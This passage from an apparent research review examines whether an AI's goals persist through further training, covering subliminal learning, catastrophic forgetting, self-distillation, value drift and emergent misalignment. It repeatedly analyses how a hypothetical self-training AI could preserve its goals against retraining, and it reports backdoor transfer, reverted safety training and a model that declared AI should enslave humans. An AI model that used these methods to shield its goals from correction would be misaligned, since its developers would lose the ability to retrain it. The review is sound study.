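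Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when students trained with LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, agreed about LoRA but also found the effect with plain gradient descent. In their experiments, it was strongest at a middle LoRA rank, weaker at higher and lower ranks, and absent when all the weights were trainable.

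Feng and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to learning rates and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every LoRA rank, but low ranks need much higher ones. With the best rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank one and weakened steadily up to rank 256. With 500,000 number sequences instead of 10,000, it was strong at every rank tested and when all the weights were trainable. Plain gradient descent also produced the effect with 100,000 different sequences, but not with 10,000 sequences repeated thirty times. Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia with plain gradient descent and all the weights trainable. So neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary, though both help when data are scarce.

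Feng and colleagues suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change that helps explain all the teacher's numbers at once. A student with many trainable weights and few examples can memorize the examples instead of learning the preference. Limiting the student's changes or giving it more data makes memorizing harder and learning the preference more likely.

The preference seems to be present in the numbers even when a student fails to learn it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, kept a model's weights fixed and searched for the system prompt that made the numbers most probable. For four animals, the search found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The search also worked for data that had almost no effect on students built on Llama 3, another language model. Those students acquired the preference when the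 researchers changed the training method, for example by training only the weights that represent individual words. Developers could use such a search to check training data, although the prompts it finds can contain invented details.

### Training that stays close to the original

An AI that trained on another system's outputs might protect its own preferences by adding a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a method called liminal training, which minimizes

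prediction error + λ KL(p₀‖p)

where p₀ and p are the next-word probabilities of the original model and the student on the training examples. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls gradually to zero.

Across five models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights, ordinary training on number sequences raised the probability of the teacher's preferred animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points. Liminal training reduced this increase to 0.2 points. When the students learned from the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, liminal training reduced the increase from 3.32 to 0.85 points. The students' mathematics scores still rose by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training, though one model's gain was 7.3 points smaller.

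The penalty worked best early in training. In another test, the teacher wrote its solutions in French. With ordinary training, a student answered English questions in French 74.6 percent of the time, averaged over the run. Applying the penalty only during the first pass reduced this to 7.3 percent, near the original model's 5.5 percent. Applying it only during the last pass reduced the rate to 39.1 percent.

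Other results cast doubt on how widely this protection would work. When Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training on their digit classifier, the student still reached 49 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent without it. The penalty slowed the student at first, but the student caught up as λ fell.

Feng and colleagues found that several penalties made subliminal learning stronger. Most of them penalized the size of the weight changes, but one was a KL penalty. In the KL experiment, the students trained on pairs of better and worse answers from an existing dataset. The researchers had picked the pairs that a teacher that preferred owls would rank most differently from an ordinary model. Quadrupling the KL penalty strengthened the students' preference for owls.

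Two differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. Liminal training directly resists changes to the outputs that carry the signal, while a limit on the weights lets the student fit those outputs as long as its weights change little. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting, whereas Yanagisawa and colleagues used one rate throughout. Liminal training might protect less well at a rate more favorable to subliminal learning.

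### Beyond favorite animals

Most of this evidence concerns simple preferences in small models. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but the experiments on its causes mostly use models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misaligned behavior in such models.

More complex traits can sometimes pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior) and a tendency to hack when working as an agent, and that they became better at counting letters. They also learned to predict the outputs of a small random network that their teacher had studied. These results depended heavily on the details of the experiment.

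The student may also acquire a preference similar to the teacher's rather than the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on numbers from a teacher with one trait changed a student's preferences for other traits. The effects fell into clusters of related traits, and students sometimes came to prefer something similar to what the teacher preferred. The changes were broad early in training and became more specific later. A successor that acquired its goals this way could end up with goals that resemble the original network's but differ from them.

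A student's preference can also depend on the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student's answers named the wolf 97.9 percent of the time with that prompt, but only 0.9 percent of the time when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. This student had not acquired its teacher's goal, because its preference for wolves did not carry over to a different prompt.

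## Further training of the same weights and what is forgotten

An AI that trains its current weights further already has its goals encoded in them, but the training could overwrite those goals. Most research on this risk measures skills, such as answering science questions or writing code. It applies to goals only if networks lose goals the same way they lose skills, and most of the experiments below don't test that.

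### Why learning one task can damage another

Catastrophic forgetting is a network's loss of earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Researchers have studied it since at least 1989. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with one task can harm another.

Suppose the water company's AI has only two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. It scores iron pipes by a + b, and the correct score is 2. The company then trains it on plastic pipes, which it scores by a alone, and the correct score is 3. Training raises a to 3, which also raises the score for iron pipes to 4. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have given both correct scores, but training on plastic pipes alone doesn't change b, because b doesn't affect their score. Mixing some iron pipes into the new records, a remedy called replay, would make training lower b as well.

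The KL divergence can show how far training has changed a network's outputs, but its value depends on which network comes first. Suppose the AI originally chose each of two pipes half the time and now chooses one of them 99 percent of the time. If p₀ stands for the original probabilities and p for the new ones, then

KL(p₀‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(p‖p₀) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

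Forward KL takes the reference network, here the original, as its first argument. It is large when the changed network has almost stopped doing something the original often did. Reverse KL takes the changed network as its first argument and is large when that network often does something the original rarely did.

### Supplied answers and the network's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the network gives to the supplied answer y. RL minimizes −A log π(y) for answers the network writes itself, where A, the advantage, measures how much better an answer did than the network's other attempts. In GRPO, a widely used method, A is the answer's reward minus the average reward for several attempts at the same question. If one of four attempts is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the advantage is 0.75 for the right attempt and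 −0.25 for each wrong one. Training on a network's own current outputs is called on-policy training.

To find out which approach causes more forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot controller to pick up a can. The RL runs rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. To measure forgetting, the researchers gave the language models six tests unrelated to the training tasks, covering abilities such as common sense, truthfulness and coding, and had the robot open and close drawers.

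Because the results depended on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. RL improved the new skill while scores on the old ones stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning could match RL on the new skill, but only with a large loss of old ones. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in old skills.

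Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so the network could do the task equally accurately in many ways. The forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent, and changes in internal activity explained 52 to 55 percent.

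In the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent of the variation. This is useful because engineers can measure the divergence on the new task but can't list every old task that a large model might forget. However, the other 29 percent is unexplained, and a low average divergence could hide a large change in a rare situation.

Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers used for training than on the training algorithm. In the digit task, the team calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other test, supervised fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained model had about the same trade-off as RL.

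Another possible explanation for why RL causes less forgetting was that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To check this, the team trained a model only on its own correct answers, and the model kept its old skills about as well as under ordinary RL. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

### Why a network's own answers keep it close

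Suppose the water company's AI chooses among three ways of repairing a pipe. It chooses a clamp 60 percent of the time, a liner 30 percent and a new section 10 percent. The clamp always fails, and the other two always work. If the AI samples its own choices and keeps only the successes, it ends up choosing the liner 75 percent of the time and the new section 25 percent. The reverse KL from its original choices is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Any other mix of the liner and the new section would have a higher reverse KL.

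If the AI trains instead on an engineer's records that always use a new section, it learns to choose that every time and gives up the liner. The reverse KL is then log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, even though the repairs work no better.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest successful solution, under simplifying assumptions about which sets of probabilities the network can represent. They measure closeness by reverse KL in the proof, but forward KL predicted forgetting better. The difference hardly mattered in the digit experiment, where reverse KL explained 93 percent of the variation in forgetting.

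This tendency protects only preferences that don't affect the reward. If the AI had valued clamps for their own sake, RL would still have removed that preference, because clamps fail. An AI might therefore keep an unrelated goal through RL but lose one that conflicts with the reward.

### Learning rates and long training runs

Comparisons of RL and supervised fine-tuning usually change several things at once, including the source of the answers, the scoring and the learning rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separated some of these by distilling teachers with 8 billion weights into students with 1 billion, on medicine, science and an arithmetic puzzle. The teacher wrote the answers in some runs and the student wrote them in others, but the teacher always supplied probabilities for every possible next word.

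The students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower of two learning rates, and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher, which was five times as large. The source of the answers made much less difference. When the team tried more learning rates on the arithmetic puzzle, students usually forgot slightly less if the teacher had written the answers. Students trained with forward KL learned the new tasks about as well at the lower rate as at the higher one, so most of the forgetting at the higher rate was unnecessary.

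These results cast doubt on the idea that a network keeps its old skills because it trains on its own answers. They are compatible with a link between KL divergence and forgetting, because a lower learning rate may also keep the network's outputs closer to the original ones. The supplied answers were also unusually favorable because they came from a teacher in the same model family. A human expert's answers might differ more from what the student would have written.

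*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that standard RL also caused catastrophic forgetting in models that learned a series of reasoning tasks with images. RL methods often penalize KL divergence from an earlier model, but they calculate the penalty on data from the current task. The paper attributes the forgetting to changes in behavior on earlier tasks, which this penalty does not measure. Keeping divergence low on each new task may therefore not be enough to prevent forgetting over a series of tasks, even though *RL's Razor* found that this divergence predicts forgetting.

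Forgetting can occur even when the training questions stay the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that repeatedly learn and forget the same questions during long RL runs. When every attempt at a question succeeds, every advantage in GRPO is zero, so the question no longer affects the weights. Training on harder questions can then slowly damage the skill until the model starts to fail the old question, which then affects the weights again. Replaying the mastered questions made training more stable.

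*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on science questions and examined the model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular tasks. The model trained with RL kept more of its original circuits but learned more slowly, and the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs did not fully predict forgetting. *CFA* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, nevertheless found that forgetting follows changes in output more closely than the size of the weight change. It proposes recording the original model's outputs for a fixed set of inputs, then penalizing the model during training for departing from them.

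### A network that teaches itself

RL needs a reward, but engineers often have only examples of good work. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a form of on-policy self-distillation, can learn from such examples. It uses the fact that a language model can often do a task better when its input includes a demonstration. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, repeat these steps:

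1. The network receives a question and writes an answer. In this role it is the student.
2. A copy of the network, the teacher, receives the same question along with an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher processes the student's answer word by word. At each point, it gives the probabilities of the possible next words, taking the expert's answer into account.
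4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move 1 to 5 percent of the way toward the student's, so the teacher slowly improves too.

The method works only if the teacher is better at the task than the student but still similar to it. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42 percent of the problems alone, as the student, and 100 percent with demonstrations, as the teacher. The teacher's outputs had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

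The table gives the model's accuracy on each new skill, in percent, and its average score on six tests of old skills.

| Training | Science: new | Science: old | Tool use: new | Tool use: old | Medicine: new | Medicine: old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

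SDFT did better than supervised fine-tuning on every new skill and lost at most one point on average, but some individual scores fell further. After training on science, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with supervised fine-tuning. Its truthfulness score fell from 47.9 to 46.5 with SDFT and to 36.8 with supervised fine-tuning. When one model learned all three skills in turn, SDFT preserved each earlier skill while the model learned the next, but supervised fine-tuning did not.

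SDFT depends on how well the model can use demonstrations. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from teachers that were given a text, although the students were not. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to make large changes with SDFT, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it did not already do so. An AI trying to preserve its goals might see this difficulty as an advantage.

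*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as a program's error message, or one of the student's successful attempts at the same question. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on programming problems, then tested it on other tasks.

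| Training | Programming (new) | Exact instructions | Hard user requests | Creative writing | General knowledge | Average of old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

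SDPO improved programming the most and reduced performance on the old tasks the least on average, but it beat GRPO there by only 0.6 points. All three methods lowered the model's creative writing score, as graded by another language model, and even SDPO lowered it by about a fifth.

### When self-teaching forgets more

SDPO did much worse when Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn (*Denser ≠ Better*, 2026). It learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4 percent in mathematics compared with GRPO's 44.7. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 percent, close to the original model's 32.7, and its tool-use score was 9.9 percent, far below the original 48.9. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

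In that run, the teacher's weights stayed fixed. When they instead moved 5 percent of the way toward the student's at every step, the model's scores fell to near zero after the third task and stayed there. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a feedback loop in which the teacher absorbs the student's errors and then reinforces them. Hübotter and colleagues had also found that training eventually broke down when the teacher always used the student's latest weights.

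Updating the teacher less often helped. In training on mathematics alone, the average score across five tests was 65.3 when the teacher moved 5 percent of the way toward the student at every step. The score rose to 71.8 when the teacher moved 40 percent of the way every ten steps, which brings it about as close to the student overall. Even a good update schedule may not prevent forgetting over a series of tasks, since the fixed teacher also failed to prevent it.

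The damage was greatest on tasks moderately similar to the training task. Mathematics training with a fixed teacher lowered the score on logic puzzles from 81.6 to 74.5 percent, while scores on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that moderately similar tasks are close enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

A teacher with extra information may favor one good answer over another for no useful reason. In the repair example, keeping the AI's own successes gave the liner 75 percent and the new section 25 percent, at a reverse KL of 0.92 from the original. If the teacher sees a report that used a new section, it might reverse those percentages. The success rate would still be 100 percent, but the reverse KL would be 1.47. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher's target is always farther from the original than the closest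 distribution with the same success rate, unless the two are identical. A student can therefore move farther than it needs to even when it writes all its own answers.

The researchers also tried to undo some of the damage after training. For each weight matrix, they kept only the 16 strongest directions of the change, at half strength. This raised the logic score from 74.5 to 79.4 percent but lowered the competition mathematics score from 56.4 to 50.2 percent. An AI that had saved its old weights could make the same tradeoff without further training.

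These results don't directly contradict those for SDFT, which used expert demonstrations, different tasks and a shorter sequence. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains why one method preserved earlier skills and the other didn't.

### When self-teaching suppresses reasoning

Thinking models are language models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, in which they check their work and change direction. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models on mathematics with teachers that could see a full solution. All five did worse on three mathematics competitions, by an average of 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

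The teacher's extra information seems to be an important part of the cause. A small thinking model improved from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when it trained on its own answers with a larger teacher that saw only the question. When the larger teacher also saw the solution, the small model fell to 35.0 percent. It fell to 30.8 percent when the teacher was a copy of itself that saw the solution. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the whole solution.

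A teacher that is given the solution has little need to correct itself, so it gives low probability to words that introduce doubt. In one example, the student wrote "but" to begin a correction that led to the right answer, yet the teacher gave that word an extremely low probability. Students of the larger teacher used "wait" 2.54 times per thousand tokens (words or word fragments) when the teacher saw solutions and 3.79 times when it did not. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this loss of self-correction lowered the scores.

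When answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the trained models did as well as before or better. They fell behind only at much higher limits, where the original models benefited from more checking. Turning off long reasoning during training prevented the loss in one model, even though the team turned it back on for the test.

Self-teaching doesn't always damage a thinking model. Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to train one on medical questions and raised its accuracy from 31.2 to 43.7 percent, with only slightly shorter answers. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5 percent. But self-teaching can weaken the habit of checking for mistakes. If the water company's AI lost that habit, its decisions might serve its goals less well, and it might be less likely to notice that further training was changing those goals.

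### A mathematical account of forgetting

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a simple model that produces old behavior with probability β and new behavior with probability 1 − β. The model can forget because β falls to zero, which the paper calls mass forgetting. The old behavior itself can also change, even if β stays above zero.

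Suppose the two behaviors don't overlap and the model already produces both correctly. If it trains by forward KL on examples of the new behavior alone, as in supervised fine-tuning, its loss is

log(1/(1 − β))

The loss is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is zero. Training therefore keeps reducing the old behavior, even though the model can still produce it perfectly. Replay helps because, if a fraction λ of the examples show the old behavior, the loss is lowest when β equals λ.

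Reverse KL leads to a different result if the target includes the old behavior. If the old behavior is a share α of the target, the best value of β is α. Training may still disturb the old behavior slightly, but the disturbance is smaller when the old and new behaviors are more distinct. The bound on this disturbance includes the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the behaviors relative to their spread. This factor is about 0.61 when δ is 2 and 0.01 when δ is 6.

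Much of the contrast arises because the two cases have different targets. The old behavior can be part of the target when training penalizes moving away from the original model, but not when it only rewards the new task. The theory therefore doesn't directly explain why RL forgot so little in *RL's Razor*, which used no such penalty. The theory also describes the result of running supervised fine-tuning indefinitely. Real runs stop earlier, which may be why Piskorz and colleagues found little forgetting at a low learning rate.

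Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that under SDFT some of the old behavior survives if the demonstrations steer the teacher strongly enough, and that the total drift is finite, though it could still be large enough to matter. Their theoretical model also leaves out the input, whereas a real network can often infer which kind of behavior a question calls for.

### From skills to goals

Goals could be easier or harder to preserve than skills. Further training may keep reinforcing a goal that guides many everyday choices, while it does not reinforce an unused skill. But a reward can work directly against a goal, as it did with the preference for clamps, and the network may then get better at the task as it loses the goal.

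The closest these studies come to measuring goals is measuring what models do by default. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from what models can do when prompted well. Its measures of default behavior include whether a model answers a request, how much information it offers, and how wordy or cautious it is. Of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that it compares, nine measured factual knowledge, two measured willingness to answer, and none measured style.

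Training seven models, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal and medical material changed their default behavior as well as their knowledge and skills. After legal training, one large model scored 0.4 percent higher on general knowledge and 0.7 percent higher on following instructions, so standard tests would have shown no problem. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4 percent, and its score for verbosity fell by 4.3 percent. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most change overall. Training on preferences between pairs of answers caused less, and sometimes restored part of what supervised fine-tuning had damaged.

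A model's default behavior is a better measure of its goals than a test score, because it reflects what the model tends to choose. The measure is still imperfect, since a model that starts refusing more requests may have come to value caution or may have become worse at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

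## What further training does to values

Further training can change the opinions a language model expresses without changing its skills. Answers to opinion questions are stated values, and they are evidence of a goal only if the model also acts on them in situations its training did not cover. Most studies of how training changes values measure stated values, and only a few measure how models act.

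### Which stage of training sets a model's opinions

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by RL or training on preferences between pairs of answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights through both stages. They asked each saved version 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic, then averaged these probabilities to get the model's stance.

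Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's stances quickly. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The difference comes from the stances in the data, since 72.3 percent of the WildChat examples on the tested topics were neutral, while 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

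Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the second stage rarely changes the values set in the first, but their figures vary by topic. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13. On climate change, two of the three methods they tested raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, both more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

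The changes were often small because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take similar stances and differ mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, the team wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, increased support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method, changed it by at most 0.02, whichever side the team rewarded. PPO penalizes KL divergence from the model at the start of the stage, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. A model's opinions can therefore survive the second stage either because the training data don't favor different ones or because a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

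Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports something similar for much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through RL. The two behaved much alike when facing moral dilemmas, refusing requests and doing a programming task that allowed cheating. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families.

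### When later training pushes the other way

An AI that trains itself further may also encounter data that contradict its present values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often give different answers. They reworded each question 25 times and built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They then trained three models with 7 billion to 8 billion weights and calculated an agreement score,

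n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees equally with both.

Training usually exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Supervised fine-tuning gave the Llama model a score of 0.72 when 60 percent of the answers were Democratic, and 0.26 when 40 percent were. On average, it exaggerated the imbalance by 13 to 17 points, depending on the model and the groups.

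Part of this exaggeration comes from counting only a model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60 percent probability on every question would score 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in the data. On questions the training had not covered, the models' opinions moved in the same direction, but less.

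The team also tested whether a last round of training could remove a preference created by earlier rounds. They trained 11 versions of each model, each on a different mixture of Democratic and Republican answers, then tried all 11 mixtures as the last round for each version. The table shows how many of the 11 versions never reached a balanced score with any last mixture. GRPO is the RL method that compares several attempts at the same question.

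| Training that created the preference | Last round | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

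A second round of supervised fine-tuning replaced the old preference most reliably, and a roughly balanced mixture of data was enough. After DPO on balanced data, however, models stayed close to their original preferences. The preferences in the last two rows had been through two rounds of training before the team tried to remove them, which may partly explain why they lasted.

Another likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt earns the same reward. A model that always gives the Republican answer never earns a reward for the Democratic one. An AI with a firm enough preference might therefore keep it through this kind of RL, even when the reward favors the opposite choice.

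Liu and colleagues repeated the Democratic and Republican experiments with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the initial LoRA weights and the random choices in RL. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. All the runs exaggerated the imbalance, but differences of a few points between methods could be due to chance. Because every seed started from the same pretrained weights, these figures don't measure how much values would vary under fresh training.

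### Old preferences beneath new ones

Two models can express the same opinions but differ in how easily those opinions change. In one test, Liu and colleagues halved the weight change from the last round of training. In Llama models that had started out Republican and become Democratic in a second round, 59 percent of the Democratic answers switched back to Republican ones, compared with 1 percent in models that had been Democratic since the first round.

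When told to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer, the models that had switched parties changed only 2 percent of their answers, compared with 14 percent for those that had always been Democratic and 39 percent for those that had started out neutral. Testing with prompts alone would have made the switched models look the most stable, although undoing half of their last update brought back most of their old answers.

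So fine-tuning could reverse a preference in the water company's AI without erasing it. Changing the weights later for an unrelated reason might bring the old preference back.

### Opinions or option numbers

Liu and colleagues' models apparently learned to favor certain numbers, and may not have learned opinions in the ordinary sense. The models answered each survey question by choosing a numbered option. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training usually reversed too, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to agree more with Republicans. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, but keeping the numbers and rewording the question as "Which statement is closer to your own view?" made little difference.

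A preference that depends on the order of the options is not a stable pattern of choice, so it is weak evidence of a goal. Ordinary assistant models without the opinion training had the same problem. On about half of the questions, they chose a different answer when the options were listed in reverse order than under the other versions of the prompt.

The same doubt applies to a distillation experiment in the study. The team trained smaller models on the opinionated models' answers to ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics problems. The teachers came in pairs that favored opposite groups, with agreement scores 62.8 points apart on average. Their students' scores differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points. Training on unrelated answers therefore transferred little of what the teachers had learned to a different network.

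### The pull of the pretrained weights

A model's behavior after fine-tuning could come mainly from its pretrained weights or mainly from the new data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two with a crossed design. They took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and fine-tuned each on both of the instruction sets that developers had originally used to fine-tune them. Three seeds per combination gave 12 models. They could then compare whether models behaved more alike when they shared pretrained weights or when they shared instructions.

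The team measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgment. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first mentioning a figure of 74 percent. They scored the difference between the two answers from −1 to 1. Biases are habits of judgment, not values, but they show up more in a model's choices than in its stated opinions.

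Models with the same pretrained weights had more similar biases. The average distance between their sets of scores was 1.18, compared with 1.33 for models with different pretrained weights. When the team grouped the same models by fine-tuning data, the average distance was 1.24 for models with the same data and 1.28 for models with different data. The pretrained weights therefore mattered more, though the groups overlapped a good deal. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

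Fine-tuning still changed the biases. One is the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much of it. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the training data, most of the models still moved in the direction associated with their pretrained weights. The weights influenced how each model responded to training in a way that its earlier behavior did not reveal.

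In *Value Drifts*, by contrast, the fine-tuning data largely determined a model's stance. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers on the topics that Bhatia and colleagues tested, whereas instruction data probably include few examples that directly teach anchoring. If so, further training would change the values that its examples express and leave others closer to where pretraining set them.

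### Reverting to pretrained behavior

Pretraining uses far more data than later training does, which might make its effects more durable. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to springs joined end to end. Pulling on the chain stretches the weakest spring most. In their theory, a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

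size of dataset × increase in KL divergence from it ≈ constant

If a model's pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as its safety training, further training would disturb its safe behavior roughly 10,000 times as much as its pretrained behavior. The proof of this assumes that the model trains on all the data together, but developers train models in stages.

In their first experiment, the team fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a version after each third of the training. They then trained later versions to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Training error was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later version imitated the earlier one, moving back toward the pretrained model, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

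In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster after a few unsafe examples and ended up less safe than models with less safety training. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearly returning to their pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

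Unsafe examples push directly against safe behavior, so this experiment doesn't show that values revert on their own. Ji and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. Their theory fits the Llama models that switched parties, whose more recent preference was easier to undo. An AI might therefore keep goals it acquired in pretraining more easily than goals it acquired later, including any its developers added to make it safe.

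### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behavior in almost every area. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model's values apparently changed because of the kind of behavior the code represented, rather than the code itself.

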